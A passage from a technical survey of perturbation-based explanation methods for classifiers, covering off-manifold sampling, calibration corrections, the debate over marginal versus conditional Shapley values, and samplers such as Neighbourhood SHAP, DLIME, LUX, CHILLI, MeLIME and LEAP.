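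*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) shows that even with the second option, a classifier's behaviour in low-density regions can still determine the result. For a 19-year-old who earns €180,000, the only records that match both known values are those of other 19-year-olds with the same income, so the average depends on the classifier's predictions for a group that is rare in its training data.

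### What trained models do outside the data

In practice, the type of model and the randomness of training determine the predictions that the data don't. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, show this for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. They drew 200 points with two features that had a correlation of 0.9, and made the outcome depend on $x_1$ alone, plus a little noise. They trained a forest on these points, and repeated the whole process 100 times. Where there were data, the forests' average prediction depended on $x_1$ alone. In the two empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, it also depended on $x_2$.

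A tree divides the feature space into boxes and predicts the average outcome of the training points in each box. A box that covers the empty corner where $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low must extend to points that are high on both features or to points that are low on both. Some trees therefore predict a high outcome in this corner and others a low one, and the forest's average lies in between. If an explanation method queries this corner, $x_2$ appears to matter.

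Hooker and Mentch also trained 100 small neural networks on the same kind of data. The networks disagreed more at points farther from the data. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) relies on the assumption that classifiers disagree more where density is lower, but does not measure this. Such disagreement would be a useful warning sign for these networks, but less useful for the forests, whose main problem was a bias they shared.

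The effect can be large enough to change how features rank. In a larger simulation with ten features and 2,000 data points, Hooker and Mentch measured importance by shuffling one column at a time and recording the loss of accuracy. Two features with a correlation of 0.9 ranked above three others with the same true effect, and often above one whose effect was 20% larger. This happened with forests and neural networks, but linear models ranked the features correctly.

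They argue that LIME escapes this criticism because it examines the model close to the data. That is fair when points are drawn tightly around a typical instance, but not for the LIME library's default sampling for tabular data, which is hardly local.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) warn in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* that people can also deliberately make a model's behaviour misleading in regions where data are scarce.

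### Correcting the classifier's probabilities

If a classifier's probabilities are unreliable for perturbed points, one could try to correct them before computing the explanation. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) propose a method for this, ReCalX, in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, 70% of all applicants with a predicted default probability of 0.7 should default. Decker and colleagues test whether a classifier stays calibrated when some features are hidden. They replace hidden values with the feature's average in tables and with zeros or a blur in images, then compare the resulting probability with the true class of the original record. LIME's tabular sampler draws random values instead of using the average, so their measurements apply to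 it only indirectly.

Their first result concerns the importance of features across a whole dataset. Let $v(S)$ be the improvement in the classifier's predictions, measured by the logarithmic loss commonly used in training, when it sees the features in a set $S$ instead of none. Then

$$v(S) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_Y \,\|\, f_\emptyset)}_{\text{bias with everything hidden}} + \underbrace{I(f_S; Y)}_{\text{information about the class}} - \underbrace{CE(f_S)}_{\text{calibration error}}.$$

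Here $f_S$ is the classifier's output with only $S$ visible, $f_\emptyset$ is its output with everything hidden, and $P_Y$ gives the true class frequencies. The calibration error is zero when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies and grows as they diverge. Because this error is subtracted, poor calibration can make informative features look unimportant.

For a single explanation, they prove an upper bound. Let $\phi$ be the list of importances for $d$ features, and $\phi^*$ the list that a perfectly calibrated classifier would have produced. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

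$$\frac{1}{d}\,\lVert \phi - \phi^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; 2\,CE_{\max} + \sqrt{8 \log(1/\delta)},$$

where $CE_{\max}$ is the largest calibration error for any choice of hidden features. This bound is too loose to be of practical use. At 95% confidence the second term alone is about 4.9, and better calibration doesn't reduce it. Shapley values computed from probabilities lie between −1 and 1, so the left-hand side can never exceed 4 anyway. The case for ReCalX therefore has to come from the experiments.

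ReCalX extends temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the classifier's raw scores by a number $T$ before converting them into probabilities. A $T$ above 1 makes the classifier less confident. Temperature scaling normally learns one $T$ from unaltered inputs, whereas ReCalX learns a separate $T$ for each level of perturbation, for example when 30% to 40% of the features are hidden. Learning these values required only 200 records, each with ten perturbed versions per level. The table gives the largest calibration error across perturbation levels for some of the datasets and neural networks tested. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network, and the other names refer to more elaborate designs.

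| Data and network | Uncorrected | Standard scaling | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, MLP | 0.476 | 0.596 | 0.053 |
| Credit, tabular ResNet | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.077 |
| Pol, tabular ResNet | 0.863 | 1.017 | 0.091 |
| Photographs with zeros, ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| Photographs with zeros, ViT | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |

Standard scaling increased the largest error in seven of the eight tabular cases, so good calibration on real records does not guarantee good calibration on perturbed ones. ReCalX reduced the largest error in every case, by between 7% and 92% for tables and by at least 80% for photographs. For tables, the uncorrected error generally grew with the share of hidden features. One image classifier, ResNet50, had its largest error when only a small part of the picture was hidden.

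The explanations changed as well. Decker and colleagues ranked features by average Shapley value, removed the top three and retrained the network. On an electricity-price dataset, the loss rose by 33% with ReCalX's ranking and by 24% with the original. The corrected explanations also changed less when the input changed slightly. An earlier paper, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025), compared explanations of photographs with the regions people consider important. For one classifier, the rank correlation rose from 0.164 to 0.240 with Shapley values, but only from 0.193 to 0.210 with LIME.

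These tests don't quite show that the explanations describe the classifier better. Even if the original classifier in the bank example used only home ownership, retraining without it would not reduce accuracy, because insurance carries the same information. An explanation can also match human attention without matching the classifier. Temperature scaling never changes which class has the highest probability, so a classifier that refuses uninsured homeowners still refuses them after the correction.

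Sridhar and colleagues study errors that do change the class. In their example, a classifier finds a tumour in a complete brain scan but returns "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant parts and leave the tumour visible. Their method, MCal, learns a linear adjustment of the raw scores so that perturbed inputs get the same class as the originals. It reduced the overall drift towards one class in tests on images, text and tables. But MCal is always fitted to the original class, even when the patches cover the tumour itself and "healthy" would be a reasonable answer. Leaving table entries blank is not a safe alternative, since the drift got worse on two datasets when they used the built-in treatment of missing values in XGBoost, a popular tree-based classifier.

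### When rare points do no harm

Burger cautions that neither low density nor broken rules prove a surrogate wrong. In the bank example, the linear surrogate for the classifier $x_1$ is exact on all four combinations, although half of them describe nobody on file. The same caution applies to Hooker and Mentch's linear models, which follow the same formula in an empty region as among the data. In a separate experiment on Adult, Burger also found that reshuffling feature values within a neighbourhood changed the coefficients more than the fidelity.

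The explanation misleads when the classifier behaves differently in the sparse region and the surrogate averages over both parts of the neighbourhood. Suppose another €10,000 of income lowers the probability of default by 0.08 among people like the bank's real applicants, but has no effect in a sparse region that contains 38% of the perturbed points. If incomes have the same distribution in both parts, an unweighted linear surrogate gives a reduction of about 0.05, which is too small for the real applicants and too large for the sparse region.

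## Should an explanation include regions where real data are rare?

Sparse regions can distort an explanation, but researchers disagree about whether to leave them out. Some hold that an explanation should describe the function the classifier computes, so any input may be queried, and unusual inputs are valuable because they can reveal a dependence that doesn't show up in the real data. Others want a description of how the classifier treats inputs that actually occur. A third group thinks the choice depends on the explanation's purpose, and that whoever produces an explanation must state the distribution it is based on. The disagreement is sharpest over Shapley values, where the first two positions correspond to different formulas.

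### Two ways to leave a feature out

Shapley values divide the gap between the classifier's output for the instance and its average output among the features. The calculation needs a value function $v(S)$, which gives the expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. With two features there are only two orders to average over, so the first feature's Shapley value is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big].$$

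Swapping the indices gives $\phi_2$, and the two values add up to $v(\{1,2\}) - v(\varnothing)$. With both features known, $v$ is the output for the instance. With neither known, it is the average output. The dispute is about the cases in between, where something has to stand in for the unknown features. Write $x_S$ for the instance's known values, $X$ for a random real input and $X_{\bar S}$ for its values on the unknown features. The two candidates are

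$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

The marginal version draws values for the unknown features from the whole population, while the conditional version draws them only from matching cases. Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" or "off-manifold" and the conditional version "observational" or "on-manifold". The data manifold is the region that real inputs occupy.

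In the earlier bank example, all the homeowners have buildings insurance, and (0,0) and (1,1) are equally common. The table shows how the two versions produce different Shapley values for an insured homeowner, (1,1), when the classifier is $f = x_1$, which depends only on home ownership.

| Version | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
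| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The two versions differ only in $v(\{2\})$, the average output when we know only that the applicant has insurance. The marginal version draws home ownership from the whole population, so half its queries are (0,1), an insured person without a home, and the average is 0.5. The conditional version averages only over people with insurance, who all own homes, so the average is 1. In the conditional version, learning about insurance therefore raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, and insurance gets an attribution of 0.25 even though the classifier doesn't use it.

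### KernelSHAP's background data

Most people who compute Shapley values get the marginal version, partly by accident. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined $v$ as a conditional expectation. As Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) point out in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Lundberg and Lee then approximated it with the marginal expectation by assuming that features are independent.

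KernelSHAP, their model-agnostic algorithm, needs a set of $K$ real records called background data. For each set $S$, it copies the instance's known values into every background record, queries the classifier on the results and averages:

$$v(S) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\big(x_S, x^{k}_{\bar S}\big).$$

Kernel SHAP keeps a set of the instance's features and fills in the rest from background records. Because $d$ features have $2^d$ possible sets, it evaluates the classifier on a sample of them and estimates the Shapley values with a weighted linear regression. The weights depend only on how many features are in the set. With four features, sets of one or three features get a weight of 1/4 and sets of two get 1/8. The method does not favour background records that resemble the instance.

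Suppose one background record is a 58-year-old with 30 years in the same job. When age is known and years in the job are not, KernelSHAP combines the refused applicant's age of 29 with those 30 years, an impossible combination. When both are unknown, it takes both from the same record, so they fit together, whereas LIME's tabular sampler would draw them separately. KernelSHAP breaks only the links between known and unknown features, but that is enough to produce many unrealistic inputs.

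### Describing the function

Janzing and colleagues argue that Lundberg and Lee's approximation is right and their definition wrong. They treat the classifier's inputs as causes of its output, and they separate the input fields from the real-world features that normally fill them. In the world, age and years in the job are linked. At the keyboard they aren't, because anyone can type a different age and leave the other fields alone. To find out what a field does, one should set it and let the other fields vary as they usually do. In the notation of causal inference, where $do$ marks a value that someone sets rather than observes, this gives

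$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big],$$

which is the marginal value function. The derivation needs no theory of how age, income and debt affect one another. The only causal fact it uses is that the inputs determine the output, and for a computer program this is certain.

They offer the two-feature example as proof that a non-zero conditional value doesn't show that the classifier uses the feature. The reverse can also happen. *Beyond Shapley Values* considers the function $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ with correlated features; *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) gives the first feature's conditional Shapley value as

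$$\phi_1 = x_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}\big(x_1 + x_1^2 - x_2 - x_2^2 - 1\big) + \frac{x_1x_2}{2}.$$

With a correlation of $\rho = 0.8$ and the instance (1, 2), this is exactly zero, even though changing $x_1$ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 2 to 5. The marginal value is 1.6 for features with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments, but these add little. They used linear functions and took a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. Marginal Shapley values came closer to this standard than conditional ones. But for a linear function, that product is the marginal Shapley value, so the experiments measured how well each method reproduces the marginal answer.

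Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, uses a related argument and also concludes that the conditional approach is unsound from a causal perspective. He attributes the difference between the versions to the assumptions each makes in place of missing causal information.

### Describing what happens to real inputs

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) make the main case for the conditional version in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. They accept that marginal values depend on the classifier's formula but deny that this is a virtue. If the bank replaced $x_1$ with $x_2$, which gives the same answer on every real record, the marginal value of home ownership would fall from 0.5 to 0, while its conditional value would stay at 0.25. If the bank were not allowed to discriminate on home ownership, the switch would make the classifier appear to comply without changing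 any applicant's outcome.

Frye and colleagues did this with a neural network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. They trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network gave the same prediction as the old one on 98.5% of the data, but the average marginal value of sex over the dataset was zero. The conditional values were similar for both networks.

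Whether the zero misleads depends on how the reader interprets it. Editing the sex field no longer changes the output, but the predictions for men and women have barely changed. A regulator concerned with the use of a protected attribute might care about the first fact, and one concerned with unequal outcomes might care about the second.

Their other main experiment tested the accuracy of the explanations. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features. In ordinary points, all the features were close to 0 or all were close to 1. In the 1% that were outliers, the first five features took the opposite value from the rest. An isolation forest, a tree-based outlier detector, classified every point correctly. They counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless the first five features got the five largest Shapley values. With very little noise in the data, a quarter of the marginal explanations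 were wrong, and with the most noise, two-thirds were. The conditional explanations were wrong much less often.

This happens because mixing some features from a point near 1 with others from a point near 0 creates an outlier, so the marginal calculation produces many outliers of its own. Frye and colleagues call the resulting explanations "unambiguously incorrect". That is a little too strong, because they judge correctness by how they generated the data rather than by how the forest computes its score. But someone who asks why a point was flagged wants to know about the five odd features, and the marginal version often doesn't identify them.

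Critics also object that nobody controls how a classifier behaves away from its training data, so querying it there is a poor way to study it, even if the aim is only to understand its formula. *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for conditional Shapley values, likewise argues that a model's output for implausible combinations has little practical relevance. This argument is convincing for impossible combinations, such as a 29-year-old with 30 years in the job, but less convincing for rare ones, such as an uninsured homeowner, who might well apply next year.

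The on-manifold position can also conflict with the aim of telling models apart. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) requires explanations to differ when two models in a Rashomon set, a group of models that make similar predictions, work differently inside. It also requires explanations to ignore how the models behave off the data. Explanations of the classifiers $x_1$ and $x_2$ can't meet both requirements, because the two classifiers differ only off the data.

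Their test of explanations, AXE, measures how well the features an explanation ranks highest predict the classifier's outputs for similar real records. It detected every case in which someone had doctored a discriminatory model to look fair. At our bank, though, insurance predicts the outputs of $x_1$ perfectly, so AXE would give a perfect score to an explanation that named insurance.

### Can conditional values be computed and trusted?

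Conditional values are much harder to obtain. The simplest method averages the classifier's output over real records that match the known values exactly. If each of the refused applicant's figures is unique in the bank's files, any one of them matches only that applicant's record. Then $v(S) = 0.62$ for every set except the empty one. If the average output is 0.22, each of the four features gets a Shapley value of 0.10, however the classifier uses them. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* shows that one of the two estimators proposed by Frye and colleagues, a neural network trained to predict $v(S)$, approaches the same answer if the network is flexible enough, though strong regularisation can prevent this. The alternative is to model the distribution and draw realistic values from it, which adds that model's errors.

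The paper also disputes that conditional values are safe from manipulation. The calculation divides by the probability of the known values, so rare inputs, such as the 19-year-old who earns €180,000, can still determine the conditional values. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 shares the instance's known values. Changing the classifier's output from 0 to 1 for that group alone raises the average output over all applicants by 0.001 but raises $v(S)$ by 1.

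In an experiment on the Adult census data, the researchers trained a network that was biased by sex, then trained it further to reverse its dependence on sex in regions away from the data. The two networks agreed on over 99% of test records. After the further training, the marginal value of sex turned negative, and the conditional value fell by more than half. For one of the two conditional estimators, however, the researchers tampered with the model that estimates $v(S)$ rather than with the classifier, so the result for that estimator concerns a different weakness.

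Their remedy, Joint Baseline Shapley, multiplies the classifier's output by the density $p$ of the input:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\; p(x_S, x'_{\bar S}),$$

where $x'$ is a fixed reference input. Outputs in sparse regions then count for almost nothing, and the value for sex barely moved in the experiment. But the method explains $f \cdot p$, so a feature can earn credit for making an input typical. In the bank example, with (0,0) as the reference, $v$ is 0.5 for (1,1) and zero otherwise. Each feature gets 0.25, and insurance is credited once more.

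### Letting the purpose decide

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think marginal and conditional values are both legitimate. Someone refused a loan wants to know about the bank's classifier, and should get marginal values. A biologist looking for genes that affect a disease cares little about one fitted model, so conditional values may be more useful.

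For the first case, they trained a logistic regression on Lending Club loans. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values, then changed up to ten of them, in ranked order, to the average. Using the marginal rankings lowered the predicted odds of default far more than using the conditional ones. This had to happen because, in a linear model, a feature's marginal value is exactly the change produced by setting that feature to its average. The test does show that conditional values are a poor guide to which fields to change, but not that applicants could change one field in real life without affecting the others.

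For the second case, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40, because these values gave credit to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped. But when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated features, marginal values did about as well. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional values needed six hours of preparation. So even in this case, it may be better to change the model and keep the marginal explanation.

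Chen and colleagues also show that conditional Shapley values can credit a feature the model does not use. They predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but when they added it to the features to be explained, it received credit and the other features' values shrank. This could help an auditor check whether a model has reconstructed a sensitive attribute that was not among its inputs, though the researchers note that a correlation analysis could do this too.

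Frye and colleagues explain that if a classifier's output equals the true probability $p(y \mid x)$, then $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ equals $p(y \mid x_S)$, the probability of the class given the known features. This probability does not depend on the classifier. They checked this on a survey of drug use with ten yes-or-no features by training a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 possible sets of features. The average gain in accuracy from adding a feature matched its conditional value in a single forest trained on all ten. So the closer a classifier's output is to the true probability, the more its conditional explanation describes the data.

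How much this choice matters to readers of explanations is a separate question. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight Shapley versions in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* and found that none made analysts' decisions more accurate.

### Neighbourhood SHAP

Marginal and conditional values both compare the instance with a population. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, propose comparing it with similar cases instead. Their method, Neighbourhood SHAP, keeps KernelSHAP's background data but weights each record by its closeness to the instance on the unknown features:

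$$v(S) \approx \frac{\sum_k w_k\, f(x_S, x^{k}_{\bar S})}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_k = \exp\!\big(-D(x_{\bar S}, x^{k}_{\bar S})^2/\sigma^2\big).$$

With a very large kernel width $\sigma$, all the weights are equal and the result is ordinary KernelSHAP. As $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero, the replacement values approach the instance's own, and every Shapley value goes to zero. In between, the Shapley values add up to the difference between the instance's output and the average output nearby. Trying another width requires no further queries, since only the weights change, and Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend plotting the Shapley values over a range of widths.

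Weighting makes the combined inputs more realistic. If the data form a ring of radius 1, combining the points (1,0) and (0,1) gives (1,1) or (0,0), neither of which is on the ring. Combining two nearby points on the ring gives a point close to the ring. In tests on four datasets, classifiers trained to tell real records from combined ones did significantly worse when the kernel was narrow.

The method was also more robust to a doctored model. The researchers used COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, to build a classifier that relied only on race for inputs that looked real and on an irrelevant column for inputs that looked artificial. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the irrelevant column had no effect on Neighbourhood SHAP, and race received a larger share of the total attribution than under KernelSHAP.

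A narrow kernel can reverse an explanation's sign. For a model of daily bicycle rentals, the temperature on one hot day had a positive marginal value and a negative neighbourhood value. The marginal value helps explain why this day differs from an average day, and the neighbourhood value helps explain why it differs from other hot days. The correlation between temperature and rentals was 0.47 overall but −0.08 among days about as hot as this one. The second correlation is very weak, so it gives the negative sign little independent support.

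Ghalebikesabi and colleagues hope to stay near the data while keeping the properties of marginal values. In the bank example, this holds only approximately. With $\sigma = 1$ and Euclidean distance, which they used in their experiments, the impossible input (1,0) gets 27% of the weight in $v(\{1\})$ instead of 50%. But home ownership gets 0.19 and insurance gets −0.07, although the classifier ignores insurance. This happens because the weights depend on which features are unknown. The record (0,0) is further from the instance when both features are unknown than when only one is, so learning about insurance changes the weighted average. Narrow kernels also make the estimates noisier where there are few background records.

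### Which disagreements are about facts?

Nobody disputes the numbers in the first table, but Janzing and colleagues regard the 0.25 for insurance as an error, while Frye and colleagues regard it as correct information about what insurance reveals. Complete knowledge of the classifier and the data would not settle this disagreement, because Janzing and colleagues are asking what the program reads, while Frye and colleagues are asking what its decisions are associated with.

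Other disagreements are factual, and evidence can settle them for a given model and dataset. One is how many queries fall in sparse or impossible regions, and Burger's measurements show how much this number varies with the features. Another is whether the classifier behaves differently in those regions. If it follows the same pattern there, as a linear model does, the complaint about uncontrolled behaviour is weak, though marginal and conditional values still differ. Experiments can also test how well conditional values can be estimated and how easily someone could manipulate them. The evidence so far indicates that they resist manipulation better than marginal values but can still be manipulated.

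In practice, the choice often depends on the software's default. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree-based models, use marginal values by default, whereas *shapr* was built for conditional ones. Two analysts at the same bank could therefore explain the same refusal differently without knowing why. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a Shapley value reported without its value function is underdetermined. If the bank published 0.25 for insurance, the figure would be correct as a measure of how well insurance predicts its decisions but false as a statement of what its classifier uses.

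## How do methods keep their samples close to real data?

To show how a classifier treats real inputs, perturbed points need to resemble those inputs. LIME's usual sampling ignores dependencies between features, a limitation that *Regional Explanations* (2026) still lists. The alternatives either build on training records or draw points from a model of the data. Most of the methods below date from 2019 to 2024, so their comparisons with LIME don't show which tool is best today. Nearly all of them need the training data, which a refused applicant or an outside auditor seldom has.

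### Reusing training records

The simplest way to avoid invented applicants is to use real ones. Zafar and Khan (2019), in *DLIME*, replace LIME's random points with training records:

1. Treat each training record as a cluster of its own, then keep merging the two most similar clusters until only one is left.
2. Undo the last few merges, back to the point where the merged clusters start to differ sharply.
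3. Find the training record nearest to the instance and take the cluster it belongs to.
4. Fit a linear surrogate to the classifier's outputs for the records in that cluster.

Empty regions get no points, and sparse regions contribute only the few real records they contain. No step is random, so every run gives the same explanation.

Zafar and Khan tested this on three medical datasets. They ran LIME and DLIME ten times each on one randomly chosen patient per dataset, then compared the features in the explanations using the Jaccard distance. This is the share of all the features in two explanations that appear in only one of them. The distance averaged 9% to 18% for LIME with random forests and 39% to 58% with neural networks. It was zero for DLIME, which follows from the method's design. Zafar and Khan didn't measure fidelity.

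DLIME's neighbourhoods can also be very large. All three datasets split into two clusters, and if the bank's data did the same, the refused applicant's neighbourhood might contain half of the bank's customers. In a small dataset, even a cluster that contains half of the data can have too few records. The hepatitis dataset had 80 usable patients, 64 of them for training, which leaves an average of 32 per cluster for a regression on about 20 features. LEAFAGE, which researchers have tested with users, also relies on training records.

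### Following dense clusters

In *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)*, Bobek and Nalepa (2023) let the neighbourhood follow the shape of the data. LUX starts with the nearest training records from each class, so that both approvals and refusals are included, and adds records near the boundary between them. It then uses the OPTICS clustering algorithm to find dense groups in the whole training set, and adds every group that already has a member in the neighbourhood. For example, if one of the refused applicant's neighbours belongs to a dense group of young engineers with car loans, LUX adds the whole group.

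LUX creates artificial points only near records about which the classifier is unusually unsure. It copies these records and moves the copies a small step towards the decision boundary. This adds almost no points to empty space, so a sparse region gets little more weight than it would from its real records alone. LUX then fits a small decision tree to the resulting points and takes a rule from it as the explanation.

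Artificial points can create branches in a decision tree that no real record reaches, which Bobek and Nalepa call phantom branches. An example would be a branch for applicants under 25 with more than 15 years in the same job. On synthetic datasets with 4 to 49 features, they measured the share of branches that contained no record from the test set. They compared their method with LORE and EXPLAN, two rule-based methods that generate more artificial data.

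| Method | Range of phantom shares | With 4 features | With 49 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUX | 0–4% | 4% | 0% |
| EXPLAN | 12–21% | 15% | 19% |
| LORE | 7–32% | 10% | 28% |

LUX's low share is expected, because its tree is built mostly on real records. Some of the other phantom branches may be empty only because the test set is small. A branch that covers 1% of real cases has a 13% chance of being empty in a test set of 200. A phantom branch can also describe the classifier correctly. It does the most harm when the explanation is also used as advice, because an applicant may be advised to aim for a combination of attributes that no one can have.

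Bobek and Nalepa also compared fidelity on 57 real datasets. LUX had the best average rank, but ranks don't show how large the differences are. On the three credit datasets, LUX's fidelity was within 0.02 of LORE's on a scale from 0 to 1.

LUX doesn't avoid sparse regions entirely. It uses SHAP values to choose the tree's splits and the direction in which it moves the artificial points. If those values come from the usual marginal version of SHAP, they depend on the classifier's predictions for unrealistic combinations of features.

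### Interpolating between real records

Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *CHILLI*, place each perturbed point on a straight line between the instance $x$ and a training record $x'$. CHILLI picks the record at random, favouring close ones, draws a number $I$ between 0 and 1, and sets

$$z = x + I\,(x' - x).$$

Interpolating with $I = 0.25$ between the 29-year-old applicant with three years in the job and a 45-year-old customer with fifteen gives a 33-year-old with six years in the job. The user can apply knowledge of the data's context by choosing a separate distance for each feature, so that 23:00 and midnight count as one hour apart. The interpolation also needs to account for the 24-hour clock, because the formula would otherwise put the midpoint between 23:00 and 01:00 at noon.

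Interpolation avoids impossible values much better than random noise does. If neither of two people has a negative debt, no point between them has one. The same holds for any rule that is a linear inequality. For example, if both people started their jobs at 16 or later, so did everyone on the line between them. In Burger's test on census data, noise that preserved the correlations still broke the rules 73% of the time.

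Favouring close records when interpolating makes samples in sparse regions rare but doesn't eliminate them. For example, if a bank lends only to students and pensioners, interpolating between a student and a pensioner can produce a sample at an age where the bank has no customers.

Anwar and colleagues tested CHILLI on models that predict numbers rather than classes, one for motorway traffic and one for air temperature. LIME's points included negative vehicle counts, and the traffic model often predicted a negative traffic volume in response. Over 25 instances per dataset, the average error of CHILLI's surrogate was 75% lower than that of LIME's for traffic and 58% lower for temperature.

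These reductions are hard to interpret, because Anwar and colleagues appear to have measured each surrogate's error on the points its own method generated, and CHILLI's points lie closer to the instance. A straight line fits almost any smooth curve better over a shorter stretch. If the curve is a parabola, halving the spread of the points cuts the typical error by 75%, whether or not the points are realistic. For one 15-minute interval, CHILLI's surrogate predicted 81 vehicles and LIME's predicted 93, while the actual count was 47.

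### Drawing from a model of the data

When there are too few real records, a generator can create synthetic ones. In *MeLIME*, Botari, Hvilshoj and colleagues (2020) offer several generators. The basic one uses kernel density estimation, which puts a small bell curve on every training record and treats the sum of these curves as the density of the data. To generate a point, MeLIME picks a random training record within a chosen radius of the instance and adds noise from that record's bell curve. Sparse regions get few points because few records lie there.

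How well this works depends on the width $h$ of the bell curves. The noise is independent across features, so it weakens their correlation. If two features have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$, points drawn across the whole dataset have a correlation of

$$\frac{\rho}{1 + h^2}.$$

Scott's rule, a common rule of thumb, sets the bandwidth to $h = n^{-1/(d+4)}$ for $n$ records and $d$ features. With 1,000 records, a correlation of 0.95 in the data falls to 0.86 in the samples with two features and to 0.69 with ten. Botari and colleagues acknowledge that this generator can be ineffective with many features. It also produces impossible values, such as negative debts.

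To handle many features, MeLIME uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. It keeps the main directions, generates points there and translates them back into the original features. The generated points can then vary less than real data. For example, if income and debt have a correlation of 0.95 and MeLIME keeps one direction, every generated point lies exactly on a line, while real customers are scattered around it.

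For images, MeLIME uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder turns the list back into an image. MeLIME encodes the instance, changes each number by a random amount up to a set limit, and decodes the result. If the decoder has learned the data well, the new images look real and mostly stay out of sparse regions. MeLIME doesn't check this, so unrealistic images from a poor decoder would go unnoticed.

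Botari and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a neural network that predicts how far along a spiral a point lies. At the instance being explained, (0, 8), the spiral runs almost horizontally, so moving one unit to the left adds about one unit of length, and the vertical position hardly matters. MeLIME's explanation reflected this, whereas LIME's gave most of the importance to the vertical position. The length is about 32 at the instance but only about 2 where the spiral's previous turn crosses the vertical axis, near 1.6. The prediction of a network that fits both turns must therefore rise by about 30 across the empty gap between them. LIME's explanation may accurately describe that rise, but it doesn't help someone who only wants to know about points on the spiral.

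In a second example, Botari and colleagues explained a random forest's classification of one iris flower. The gap between surrogate and classifier was about 0.12 for LIME and at most 0.04 for MeLIME. As with CHILLI, the smaller gap could come from following the data or just from staying closer to the instance.

### Sampling in a local subspace

Jia, Bailey and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Quality of Explanations with Local Embedding Perturbations*, start from a measure of how many dimensions the data fill near a point. If the data lie along a line, doubling the distance from a point doubles the number of neighbours within reach. If they fill a plane, it quadruples the number. The local intrinsic dimension (LID) is the exponent in this relationship. With distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to the $k$ nearest training records, in ascending order, their estimate is

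$$\mathrm{LID} = -\left(\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \ln\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

Ten neighbours at distances of 1, 2, 3, …, 10 give an LID of 1.1, close to the 1 expected on a line. A point far from all the data has neighbours at nearly equal distances. If these distances run from 10.1 to 11 in steps of 0.1, the LID is 21, even if the data have only two features. A perturbed point with a much higher LID than the instance therefore probably lies far from the data.

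LEAP first finds the training records nearest to the instance, taking five times as many records as there are features. It applies principal component analysis to these records alone and keeps about as many directions as the instance's local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). It then spreads 500 points evenly around the instance in this subspace and converts them back to the original features. The points largely avoid the sparse regions to either side of the data, but they can still fall in gaps within the subspace because they are spread evenly there.

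Jia and colleagues compared LEAP with three other samplers. The random noise sampler adds independent noise centred on the instance. The ball sampler, from Laugel and colleagues, draws points evenly within a ball that extends to the nearest record of the other class. The gradient sampler moves the instance in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. The second column of the table shows the average LID of the sampled points in a test with two features, where the instances themselves had an average LID of 1.37. The third column shows how well a linear surrogate recovered the known coefficients of a logistic regression, averaged over eleven real datasets. The maximum score is 1.

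| Sampler | LID of its points | Match with true coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP | 1.4 | 0.92 |
| Ball | 2.4 | 0.62 |
| Gradient | 6.9 | 0.77 |
| Random noise | 18.4 | 0.86 |

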